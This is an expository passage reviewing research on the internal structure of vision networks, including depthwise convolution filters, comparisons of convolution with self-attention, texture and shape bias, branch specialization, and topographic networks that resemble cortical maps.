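Depthwise convolution keeps all the channels and restricts the spatial filters instead. For a layer with $C$ channels in and out and filters of $k\times k$ pixels, the numbers of weights are

$$\text{ordinary: } k^2C^2\qquad\qquad \text{depthwise separable: } k^2C+C^2$$

With 64 channels and 7 × 7 filters, an ordinary layer has 64 × 64 = 4,096 spatial filters and 4,096 × 49 = 200,704 weights. A depthwise separable layer has 64 spatial filters with 64 × 49 = 3,136 weights, plus 4,096 weights for mixing the channels, for a total of 7,232.

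The restriction also changes where the weights are. The mixing step contains more than half of the 7,232 weights, and its share grows with the number of channels, reaching 94% at 768 channels.

### Recurring shapes in trained filters

In an ordinary network, the filters after the first layer look like noise. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, found that depthwise filters look much more orderly, even in the deepest layers. They collected more than a million trained filters of each of two sizes and trained an autoencoder to compress each filter to a single number and then reconstruct it. As they varied that number from 0 to 1, the reconstructions passed through about ten recognisable shapes. The most common in ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network, were differences of Gaussians with a positive or negative centre. Others resembled derivatives of these, which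 respond to edges or bars.

The method could classify 97% of the filters in the Tiny version of ConvNeXtV2, but only 57% in ConvMixer, another depthwise network. The criterion was fairly lenient: it allowed a cosine dissimilarity of up to 0.3, so a filter could count as a match when the standard shape accounted for only about half of its variation. The paper also reports that more accurate networks tend to have more classifiable filters, but among ConvNeXtV2 versions trained on the same data, the share falls from 97% in Tiny to 91% in Large and 82% in Huge as accuracy rises.

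Depthwise networks still have the familiar edge detectors at the input, because their first layer is an ordinary convolution that learns Gabor-like filters. Babaiee and colleagues left this layer out of their analysis. Many of the filters they analyzed, especially in late layers of ConvNeXtV2, are shaped like a cross. The team could not explain this shape, and the standard models of biological receptive fields do not account for it.

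A follow-up paper, *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2025), reports that networks also work well with frozen depthwise filters taken from networks trained on other datasets. This is evidence that even the filters in deep layers are not specialised for particular classes.

### Eight filters in place of 49,632

Babaiee and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of filters that could replace all the others. They took 50 evenly spaced filters from the autoencoder and replaced every trained filter $f$ in a network with the closest match of the form $af'+b$, where $f'$ is one of the 50 and $a$ and $b$ are adjustable numbers. They then removed candidates one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal harmmed ConvNeXtV2-Tiny's performance least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten remained. A second search among close variants of the best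 ten produced a final set of eight.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after replacement, with no further training.

| Network | Trained filters | Original | 50 evenly spaced | 10 evenly spaced | 8 selected | 8 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 75.4% | 1.0% | 76.7% | 0.10% |
| ConvNeXtV2-Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 82.8% | 0.09% |
| HorNet-Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 79.4% | 66.3% | 76.0% | 0.96% |

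HorNet is a depthwise network with a rather different design, and the search never used it.

One of the eight filters is a small Gaussian, which blurs slightly, and another is close to a difference of Gaussians. Two are first derivatives of a Gaussian, one horizontal and one vertical. The other four are fine-scale differences between neighbouring pixels, and one consists mostly of two adjacent weights, −0.46 and 0.85. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* replaced all eight with idealised versions calculated from a formula, and a network using them was almost as accurate. Letting the network learn the widths of the idealised filters improved accuracy very little, so the small irregularities of the learned filters seem not to matter.

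### What the mixing weights contribute

The fall from 86.3% to 82.8% is small for such a drastic change, but the 49,632 filters of ConvNeXtV2-Huge contain only about 2.4 million of its 660 million weights. Replacing them leaves more than 99.6% of the weights unchanged, including all those that combine channels.

The 0.1% accuracy with random filters, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, doesn't show that a network needs the selected eight. A random 7 × 7 pattern typically has a correlation of only about 0.14 with a given filter, so even the best-fitting copy keeps little of the original shape. The other weights had also adapted to the old filters and were not retrained. The comparison does show that the trained filters resemble the selected eight much more than they resemble random patterns.

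Training from scratch is a better test of what a network needs. With the eight filters frozen from the start, ConvNeXtV2-Tiny reached 82.7%, compared with 82.5% for the normal version trained without extra pretraining. HorNet-Tiny reached 81.8% instead of 82.3%. The frozen filters clearly helped on small datasets. One small ConvNeXt model reached 66.4% with them on a collection of pet breeds with 3,680 training images, but only 36.3% when it learned its own filters. The eight filters are therefore sufficient, but these comparisons don't include networks trained from scratch with eight frozen random filters, which would show whether the particular shapes matter.

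Other experiments suggest that they may matter less than one would think. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) froze the spatial filters of several networks at their random starting values and trained only the channel mixing. The networks performed nearly as well as fully trained ones. *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) gives the reason, which is that mixing can build new filters from old ones. If two channels carry the same map $F$ and have the filters $K_1$ and $K_2$, an output that weights them by $w_1$ and $w_2$ is

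$$w_1(K_1 * F)+w_2(K_2 * F)=(w_1K_1+w_2K_2)*F$$

where $*$ stands for convolution. The result is the same as that of a single new filter, $w_1K_1+w_2K_2$.

For example, weighting the horizontal Gaussian derivative by $\cos\theta$ and the vertical one by $\sin\theta$ gives an edge filter at angle $\theta$, so these two filters are enough for every orientation. A depthwise network can therefore detect diagonal edges even if none of its spatial filters is diagonal. The mixing weights create the diagonal orientation, so someone who inspected only the spatial filters would wrongly conclude that the architecture had removed the feature.

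For the same reason, a difference-of-Gaussians filter deep in a depthwise network differs from a centre-surround cell in the retina. The retinal cell responds to light and dark in the image, while the deep filter acts on a channel that earlier layers have filtered and mixed. The filter's shape alone therefore doesn't determine which images activate the units that use it.

### Shared spatial patterns in ordinary networks

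Guth and Ménard (2024) separated spatial from channel structure in VGG, a network with ordinary convolutions, in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*. They pooled all the spatial filters in each layer and calculated their principal components. From the second layer on, the leading components were nearly the same in every layer. They were also similar across filter sizes (3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels) and across networks trained on three different datasets. The filters of ordinary networks therefore have a simple structure as a group, even though each one may look like noise.

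Guth and Ménard tested whether these patterns are enough by building a version of VGG in which every channel passes through ten frozen filters, made from the first five components and their negatives. They trained only the mixing weights, and the network recovered most of its original performance. This agrees well with the eight-filter result, even though the components came from networks whose design did not force them to share spatial filters. Still, principal components are blends, as they were for Olshausen and Field's photographs, and any large collection of smooth filters might have similar ones.

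To compare two networks' mixing weights, Guth and Ménard rotated one network's activity to match the other's as closely as possible, then compared the directions in which the weights varied most. These directions were similar for networks trained on different sets of photographs, though less so in deeper layers.

They also trained networks on ImageNet pictures with random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising. The spatial components came out almost the same as with true labels, but the mixing weights differed. Their similarity to those of normally trained networks was only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is as close as the measurement allows. Two networks can therefore have nearly identical spatial filters even when one has learned to recognise objects and the other has only memorised random labels.

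## Convolution compared with self-attention

Depthwise networks and networks with a bottleneck still use convolution, while vision transformers replace it with self-attention. Transformers also cut the image into patches, often read the label from a different place in the network, and tend to be larger. Researchers often train them on more images or for another task. Any of these changes, not just self-attention, could cause a difference between the two kinds of network.

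Convolutional and self-attention networks differ little on some broad measures. Mahner and colleagues found no clear effect of architecture on average universality, and *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) reports that, with matched training, both kinds of network match the human ventral stream about equally well. They differ more clearly in how successive layers change the representation and in which parts of an image determine the label.

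### Early access to the whole image

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared four vision transformers with two ResNets. All six had learned to classify images from JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images, so the data and the task were the same, but the networks differed in size. ViT-L/16, one of the transformers, has about 304 million weights, and ResNet-50 has about 26 million.

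The team used CKA to compare layers within each network and between the two kinds of network. The ResNets fell into distinct stages, with little similarity between early and late layers. In the transformers, similarity stayed high across most of the network. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer's, and the upper half resembled the next third. The transformer's last layers were unlike any in the ResNet. A high CKA doesn't mean that two layers contain the same detectors.

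One possible reason for the difference is that a transformer's early layers can combine distant parts of the image, while a ResNet's early layers can combine only nearby parts. Each transformer layer runs several copies of self-attention in parallel, called heads. For each head, Raghu and colleagues calculated the average distance between a patch and the patches it draws on, weighted by attention. For example, a head that gives a weight of 0.7 to a patch 16 pixels away and 0.3 to one 160 pixels away has an average distance of 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 160 ≈ 59 pixels. In the lowest layers, some heads drew on nearby patches and others on the whole image, while in the highest layers all heads drew on the whole image.

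The global heads also produced different features. Raghu and colleagues selected groups of heads from the first block by attention distance, and the groups with longer distances were steadily less similar to early ResNet layers. All these heads belong to the same trained network, so data, task and size can't explain the trend. Raghu and colleagues call this an interventional test, but they selected heads by distance rather than changing the distance itself, so the heads may also have differed in other ways.

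The uniformity of the layers has a better-established cause, which is skip connections rather than self-attention. A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so features can pass through unchanged. Both kinds of network have them, but in the transformers, what came through the skip connection was larger relative to the block's own contribution than in the ResNet. Raghu and colleagues then trained transformers with the skip connections of one block removed. The layers before that block had very little similarity to the layers after it, although every block still used self-attention. Removing the connections from a middle block also lowered performance by 4%.

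A third difference also depends on a design choice that has little to do with attention. In a transformer's last layers, the vector for each patch still resembled its part of the image, while a ResNet's late features were much less tied to location. But a standard vision transformer predicts the label from an extra vector, the class token, while a ResNet first averages its features over all positions. When the team trained a transformer that averages like a ResNet, its late layers became much less tied to location.

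### Locality learned from data

Raghu and colleagues also trained their two largest designs on ImageNet alone, which has 1.3 million images, compared with 300 million in the larger dataset. The early layers of these networks did not learn to attend locally, and the networks were much less accurate. The architecture and size were the same, so the difference came from the training images, though the two datasets differ in content as well as number.

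Convolution is local by design, while self-attention allows almost any pattern of weights, including a local one. Neighbouring patches in photographs often belong to the same edge or surface, so combining neighbours first is useful, and self-attention learns to do this when trained on enough images. The need to learn this from data could explain why Dosovitskiy and colleagues' transformers needed so much of it to do well.

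Early locality therefore depends on the combination of architecture and data. A researcher who compared the two architectures only on ImageNet would overestimate how much locality depends on convolution. Learned locality also differs from the locality built into convolution, because the well-trained transformers kept global heads alongside the local ones.

Training on only 3% of JFT-300M, about 9 million images, was enough for a transformer's lower layers to resemble those of one trained on the full collection. The higher layers needed considerably more data, especially in the larger of the two transformers tested.

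### Similar results through different steps

Two networks can end with similar representations but take different steps to get there. For example, one might separate objects by shape and then by colour, while the other does the reverse. In January 2026, Mahaut and Baroni examined this in four large models using information imbalance, their nearest-neighbour measure.

| Model | Main operation | Training | Weights | Low-level features in late layers | Change from layer to layer |
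|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Self-attention | Classification | 304 million | Reduced | Smooth |
| ConvNeXt | Depthwise convolution | Classification | 350 million | Reduced | Irregular |
| DINOv2 | Self-attention | Self-supervised | 1,136 million | Kept | Smooth |
| iGPT | Self-attention | Predicting the next pixel | 1,362 million | Kept | Very small |

Layers at similar relative depths generally predicted each other best. The exception was iGPT, whose layers were all much alike and most similar to the early layers of the other models. It grouped images by meaning best in its middle layers and partly lost that grouping in later ones, which makes sense for a model that has to output pixels.

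To measure low-level features, Mahaut and Baroni sorted images by edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness. In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared a low-level category with it, compared with about 15% by chance. In late layers, this share fell in ViT and ConvNeXt but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. ViT and ConvNeXt use different operations but were both trained to classify, so the drop seems to depend more on the training objective than on the architecture. Size might also contribute, since DINOv2 and iGPT are more than three times as large as the other two models.

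The smoothness of the changes does seem related to architecture. ViT and ConvNeXt are the best pair for judging this because both are classifiers of similar size, though Mahaut and Baroni did not train them side by side. In ConvNeXt, the imbalance between the middle layer and its neighbours jumped from about 0.2 to 0.3 and back within a few layers. A simple classifier trained to detect pizza at each layer of ConvNeXt reached 100% accuracy early on, dropped to 50% for a few layers and then spiked repeatedly. Mahaut and Baroni suggest that this may be because convolution can only make local combinations.

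In their additional models, training and size also affected the irregularity, which complicates this explanation. A ConvNeXt trained with the self-supervised objective of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, changed much more smoothly than the ConvNeXt classifiers, though still less smoothly than the transformers. Smaller ConvNeXt classifiers were more erratic than the largest one. The remaining gap might come from the strong skip connections that Raghu and colleagues found in transformers, since these would also make successive layers similar.

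### Transformers trained on retinal waves

Before birth, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina. In *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) tested whether such waves could organise a network without convolution. They looked for three signatures of newborn visual systems: early layers sensitive to edges, later layers sensitive to shapes, and receptive fields that grow from layer to layer.

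The team trained small transformers, with four to six layers and 23 to 36 million weights, on up to 160,000 images from a simulation of retinal waves in chicks. The self-supervised training rewarded similar activity for images less than about 300 milliseconds apart and different activity for images further apart.

For edges, the researchers showed each network lines at ten angles and compared its similarity matrix with an ideal one, in which similarity halves with every 10 degrees of rotation. For shapes, they used 16 objects that combined four shapes with four colours, and measured whether objects with the same shape or the same colour produced more similar activity. They estimated receptive fields by calculating which pixels most affected the centre of each layer.

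Untrained transformers had none of the three signatures. They grouped the objects by colour, and their receptive fields hardly grew with depth. After training, all three appeared in all three sizes of network and became stronger with more images.

When Pandey and colleagues shuffled the order of the images, the signatures did not appear. The shuffled images were just as colourless, so the absence of coloured objects in retinal waves cannot alone explain why the networks grouped objects by shape. But shuffling also removes any reason for neighbouring images to look alike, which leaves the network with almost nothing to learn. This control therefore shows that the networks need related images, but not that they need smooth motion in particular.

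Pandey and colleagues did not train a convolutional network for comparison, because convolution builds in some of the structure they wanted to see emerge, such as receptive fields that grow with depth. Earlier researchers trained convolutional networks on still images of retinal waves, with other objectives, and found features like those in V1. These results suggest that edge sensitivity can arise from retinal waves with either convolution or self-attention. They don't show that self-attention is what makes a network resemble a newborn brain. The edge test also compares whole layers, so it doesn't show that any single unit detects edges.

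The experiment also qualifies the result about local attention. These transformers developed smaller receptive fields in early layers after training on 160,000 images, while Raghu and colleagues' networks did not learn local attention in early layers from 1.3 million. The two teams used different measures, and the wave networks were much smaller and learned from simpler images. The amount of data needed evidently depends on the network, the images and the objective.

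In *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on the same 64 million frames from head-mounted cameras, using the same self-supervised method. In the baseline version, a simple classifier on top of either network labelled ImageNet images with 49.5% accuracy. On finer distinctions, such as models of car and kinds of flower, the transformer averaged 50.6% and the ResNet 33.8%. The transformer has more than three times as many weights, so size may explain some of the gap.

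### Texture bias in ImageNet classifiers

People recognise a cat by its outline even if its fur looks like elephant skin. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks do the same. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images with the shape of one category and the texture of a different one. The standard score is

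$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers}+\text{texture answers}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, the most shape-biased of the four networks, and 22.1% for ResNet-50. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is known for its curve detectors but had a shape bias of 31.2%, so it classified these images mostly by texture.

Classifying ImageNet photographs doesn't require much knowledge of shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 whose units depend only on small patches of the image. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, the correct class was among the network's five best guesses for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a random painting, which made texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape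 bias of 81%. The architecture, task and size hadn't changed, so texture bias is not built into convolution.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that less drastic changes to the training images also raise shape bias. Networks usually train on random crops that can be as small as 8% of the picture, so an object's outline is often missing. Larger crops and simple distortions increased shape bias step by step. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

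| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortions applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The fall in accuracy suggests that texture really is useful for ImageNet, which contains many dog breeds of similar shape.

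Hermann and colleagues also made the most direct test of self-attention. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version in which attention over a small neighbourhood replaced every convolution, and trained both on ImageNet labels with the same settings. The shape bias was 23.2% with convolution and 20.2% with attention. Each figure comes from a single comparison, so the small gap may be chance, but there is no sign that attention reduces texture bias. Because the attention was local, the test shows only the effect of letting the weights depend on the image, not the effect of access to the whole image.

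A texture-biased network may still contain information about shape. A simple classifier using the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer could identify the shape in the mixed images with 77.9% accuracy and the texture with 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Texture bias therefore describes which features determine the network's label, and a network can have shape features that have little influence on its answers.

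### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticize the test with mixed images in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture taken from another image also covers the background, so it takes up more area than the shape, and that it contains fragments of shape. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking icons that showed outlines, which may have steered them towards shape.

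Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy people and networks kept. They divided images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt overall shape, then used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths it but spares edges.

| | Weights | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture |
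|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 26 million | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 26 million | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ViT | 87 million | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| ViT trained with captions (CLIP) | 87 million | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after the finer shuffle. The ViT, despite its size, kept barely more than ResNet-50 with modern training. Two other transformers kept 71% and 73%, so architecture may have a modest effect, but the networks differed in size and training. Some of the modern training methods resemble the shuffling test, which could have given the networks trained with them an advantage.

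Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture, but their own measurements make this less certain. With nearly the same settings, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The shuffle may have impaired the networks more partly because it removed more of the feature it targeted.

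### Visual anagrams

Another weakness of shape bias is that it can rise when a network gets worse at texture without getting any better at shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that avoids this. Each pair of images uses the same 16 square tiles, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other.

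A diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps, created the pairs. For a wolf and elephant pair, it estimated at each step how to make the current picture more like a wolf and how to make the rearranged tiles more like an elephant. It then put the tiles back in their original order and combined the two estimates. The test has 72 pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both animals correctly, so random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%.

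Both images contain the same tiles, so only the arrangement of the tiles distinguishes the animals. A model might still recognise an animal from small details where the tiles meet, but BagNets, which are good at using such details, scored only 1% to 6%.

The best of the 86 models tested were all transformers, and they came close to people. They were DINOv2, which learned without labels, and the SigLIP and EVA-CLIP models, which learned to match images with text. But self-attention is clearly not enough for a high score, because other transformers did badly. ViT-B/16 scored 23.6% when trained on labels, not far above ResNet-50's 16.7%, while the SigLIP version scored 77.8%. The two ViT-B/16 models have nearly the same architecture, size and ImageNet accuracy, but they differ in their training data, their objective and how the researchers read out their answers.

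Training on repainted images greatly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Training on adversarial examples had little or no effect on the score either. Doshi and colleagues also found that removing the foreign texture from the background of the mixed images raised shape bias considerably, which supports one of Burgert and colleagues' objections.

To find out what a successful transformer relies on, the team restricted the attention of a DINOv2 model that scored 61.1%. Limiting each patch to drawing on patches within one or two steps lowered the score sharply, most of all in the middle layers. The score hardly changed when each patch could draw only on patches further away. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels depended less on distant patches.

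The researchers changed only the attention of a finished network, so data, objective and size stayed the same. This is good evidence that DINOv2 uses attention between patches to recognise the arrangement. The evidence that distance matters is weaker, because one restriction removed far more patches than the other. DINOv2 divides the image into 256 patches, and at most 13 of them, including the patch itself, lie within two steps of any patch. The first restriction therefore removed at least 243 patches, and the second at most 13. Removing 243 patches at random would show how much of the drop comes from losing distant patches and how much from losing so many.

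The experiment also can't show that a convolutional network would fail. Units in its later layers can cover most of the image too, and the convolutional networks that Doshi and colleagues list were not trained with the same objectives as the top-scoring models. The DINOv3-trained ConvNeXt in Mahaut and Baroni's study would be a fairer comparison, especially with a DINOv3 transformer of about the same size.

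## Parallel branches and wiring costs

Some networks divide a layer's channels into parallel branches that can't use each other's results until they rejoin. This restricts the exchange of information, whereas self-attention allows it between distant parts of an image. The order of the channels is arbitrary in an ordinary layer, but in a branched layer it matters which branch a feature is in, because the feature can combine only with others in the same branch.

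### Colour filters and curve detectors in separate branches

The first known case of specialised branches arose by accident in AlexNet. Its designers trained it on two graphics processors and, for efficiency, split its first two layers into halves that connect only after the second layer. One half developed black-and-white Gabor filters, and the other developed detectors for coarse patches of colour. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021), an article in the Circuits series, reports that the same division recurs in retrained copies of AlexNet, in other architectures with split early layers, and in networks trained on photographs of places.

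Voss and colleagues suspect a feedback loop, though they offer this as an intuition and did not test it. If one half happens to start with slightly more colour filters, second-layer units that combine colours will work better in that half, since they can't reach the filters in the other. Those units make additional colour filters more useful in the same half, so the small initial difference grows.

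Most layers of InceptionV1 have four branches with filters of different sizes. The branch with 5 × 5 filters is the smallest and often the most specialised.

| Layer | Feature family | Share of the layer's units in the 5 × 5 branch | Family members in that branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | Black-and-white versus colour detectors | 32 of 256 | 9 of 9 |
| mixed3b | Curves, circles, spirals and related shapes | 96 of 480 | 30 of 30 |

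If the nine colour detectors had been placed at random, each would have had a 1 in 8 chance of being in this branch, and the chance of all nine being there would be about $(1/8)^9$, or 1 in 134 million. For the 30 curve-related units, the chance would be less than 1 in $10^{20}$. Voss and colleagues chose these families because they looked striking, so these figures overstate the evidence against chance, but hardly by enough to make chance a plausible explanation.

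Filter size is a more serious concern, because curves may be easier to detect with larger filters. Voss and colleagues reply that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent layers with fairly similar features. If filter size alone determined which branch a feature formed in, the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3a should contain curves and that of mixed3b should contain colour detectors, but neither does. Size could still contribute in InceptionV1, but it can't explain AlexNet's division, since the two halves have filters of the same size.

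In a small follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) looked for specialised branches in five later layers of InceptionV1. Bozoukov trained an autoencoder on each whole layer and measured how much of each feature lay in each branch. The 5 × 5 branches of mixed4b to mixed4e seemed to favour animals, from animals in particular poses in mixed4b to particular kinds of dog in mixed4e. Colour features in mixed4d lay largely in a 1 × 1 branch.

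This evidence is much weaker than the earlier counts because it consists of selected examples. One animal feature in mixed4c counts as specialised because the 5 × 5 branch supplies about 40% of its norm, the length of its direction in the layer's activity. Bozoukov doesn't specify whether the 40% is a share of the length or of the squared length. The branch has 64 of the layer's 512 units, so a random direction would have about 12.5% of its squared length there, or about 35% if measured by length. If the 40% refers to length, it is barely above chance.

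### Sorting features that already exist

Networks without branches also learn Gabor filters and colour detectors. Voss and colleagues looked for the same division in the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. They took the absolute values of the weights between the two layers and extracted the main patterns of connection. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white. Colour filters and Gabor filters tend to feed different units in the next layer, even though nothing prevents them from mixing.

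The second pattern seemed to be spatial frequency. This suggested that a network with more than two branches would also sort its filters by frequency, so the team trained a small network with four. One branch developed high-frequency black-and-white filters and another developed low-frequency colour filters. The other two developed middle-frequency filters, mostly black and white in one and colour in the other. This matched the prediction, but the evidence comes from a visual inspection of the filters in one small network. Voss and colleagues didn't measure whether branching also changes how many filters of each kind a network learns.

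Partly separating two branches may not be enough to make them specialise. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two modules of 25 units. Each module received one handwritten digit, and the only information it needed about the other digit was whether it was odd or even. Specialisation was weak even with fewer than about 11% of the possible connections between the modules, and rose sharply only as the separation became almost complete. It also depended on a shortage of units or connections, and on the two digits varying independently. These are toy networks, but they suggest that the complete separation of AlexNet's early halves matters.

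### Pathways for form and motion

The mammalian visual cortex also has parallel routes, a ventral stream that supports recognition and a dorsal stream that supports movement and the perception of motion. *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways* (Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a network could develop both streams from a single objective.

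They used two versions of a ResNet that processes video. One had a single pathway, while the other split after the first convolutional layer into two identical pathways, each with half as many channels, which rejoined at the end. Both learned by contrastive predictive coding, in which a network uses the past and present of a clip to predict its own representation of what comes next. They also trained both designs to recognise human actions using labelled videos.

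They used representational similarity analysis to compare each layer with calcium recordings from five visual areas of mice watching natural films. They treated three areas as more ventral and two as more dorsal, though this division is less clear in mice than in primates.

| Training | One pathway | Two pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting video | Ventral-like | One ventral-like, one dorsal-like |
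| Recognising actions | Ventral-like | Both ventral-like |

Only the combination of two pathways and predictive training produced both kinds of representation. The clearest gain was in the most dorsal area, where the one-pathway network did no better than an untrained one. In the other dorsal area, the two designs scored about the same. The two-pathway network had fewer weights than the one-pathway network (285,000 versus 435,000), so extra capacity can't explain the gain. Using more than two pathways didn't improve the match.

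The ventral-like pathway was better at classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, while the dorsal-like pathway was better at judging which of four directions a cloud of dots was moving in. When only 20% of the dots moved together, the dorsal-like pathway was still right almost 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy improved with longer clips, while the ventral-like pathway's fell to around chance.

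Bakhtiari and colleagues think that prediction requires two incompatible kinds of feature: ones that recognise a shape regardless of its motion, and ones that follow motion regardless of shape. In a single pathway these compete, and shape features dominate. But similarity analysis compares whole layers, so the one-pathway network might contain too few motion units to affect its score. The main experiments tested motion judgments only in the two pathways and an untrained network. Testing them in the trained one-pathway network would show whether the split created motion features or moved existing ones into a separate layer.

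The design does not determine which pathway will handle motion. In a follow-up, Bakhtiari and Richards (2022) trained one pathway to estimate the viewer's own movement before training both together, and this was enough to control which role each pathway took. Other kinds of network may need a stronger constraint to separate at all. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (a 2025 study of recurrent networks) divided units into two groups and gave them a memory task with two independent parts. The groups' roles stayed mixed unless training also penalised the information the groups shared.

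### A penalty on differences between neighbours

Brains don't have perfectly sealed branches, but they do pay for long connections, which take up space and energy. Placing neurons with similar responses close together may reduce that cost. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, built this idea into a ResNet-18 by giving the units in each layer fixed positions on a simulated sheet of cortex. They called the result a topographic network. It minimises

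$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\sum_k \alpha\,\mathrm{SL}_k,\qquad \mathrm{SL}=1-\mathrm{corr}(r,D),\qquad D_i=\frac{1}{d_i+1}$$

where $k$ runs over the layers. The list $r$ contains the correlation between the responses of each pair of nearby units, and $d_i$ is the distance between the units in pair $i$. The task loss is self-supervised and uses altered copies of each photograph. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.25.

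If three units sit in a row, one millimetre apart, the adjacent pairs have $D=1/2$ and the outer pair has $D=1/3$. The penalty is 0 if the responses of adjacent units have a correlation of 0.6 and those of the outer pair 0.2, and it is 2 if these values are swapped. Correlations of 0.3 and 0.1 would also give a penalty of 0, because the penalty depends only on the relative pattern of the correlations.

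Convolution makes such maps hard to form, because changing one filter changes its copies across the whole sheet. Margalit and colleagues therefore first trained an ordinary network and rearranged its units until neighbours responded similarly to striped patterns. They then fixed the positions, reset all the weights to random values and trained the network again with the penalty.

An early layer developed a smooth map of preferred orientations, like the orderly columns of primates, with pinwheels, points around which the preferred angle passes through every orientation. The map had 2.0 to 2.3 pinwheels per square as wide as the spacing between columns. Macaques have about 3.1, and networks trained without the penalty had 0.2 to 0.8. A later layer had patches of units selective for faces, bodies, written characters and places, similar in number and size to those in people. It also had patches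 for objects, which the human recordings lacked. Networks trained without the penalty had no clear patches.

The penalty changed the features as well as their positions. Only 20% to 31% of the units in the early layer were sharply tuned to orientation, compared with 35% to 50% without the penalty and 45% of neurons in macaque V1. In the later layer, the effective number of dimensions fell from 27.8 to 13.2, closer to the human value of 16.7. The penalty also reduced ImageNet accuracy from 48.5% to 43.9%.

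The network never minimised wiring directly. Margalit and colleagues estimated afterwards the length of fibre needed to connect active units in successive layers, and found that stronger penalties reduced it. This is consistent with a wiring cost in the brain, but it doesn't show that such a cost produced the brain's maps.

### Later topographic networks

Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, avoided the preliminary rearrangement by not sharing weights. They penalised differences between the weights of neighbouring units. The networks again developed smooth orientation maps with pinwheels, and clusters for faces, scenes and tools. Without the penalty, the networks had scattered, salt-and-pepper maps like those of rodents.

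These networks learned from category labels. In Margalit and colleagues' test, a network trained on labels formed orientation maps but no category patches, so whether self-supervision is necessary seems to depend on the rest of the design. In Lu and colleagues' results, most of the drop in accuracy came from giving up shared weights. Accuracy was 43.2% for a convolutional network, 36.9% without weight sharing, and 36.0% when a moderate smoothness penalty was also added.

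Without weight sharing, features can also differ between parts of the image. Lu and colleagues found the greatest variety of orientation detectors near the centre, where objects usually appear in the training photographs. When they shifted all the photographs towards the bottom right, the region of greatest variety moved with them.

The form of the penalty also matters. In *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, Truong and Hasson (2025) arranged 121 units of small image classifiers in a grid and compared a penalty on differences in neighbours' weights with one on differences in their activity. The two penalties produced different orientation tuning, and the weight penalty made the networks more resistant to noise. A penalty may not be necessary, however. In *Local lateral connectivity is sufficient for replicating cortex-like topographical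 organization*, Qian, Dehghani and colleagues (2024) obtained clusters by connecting neighbouring filters within a layer.

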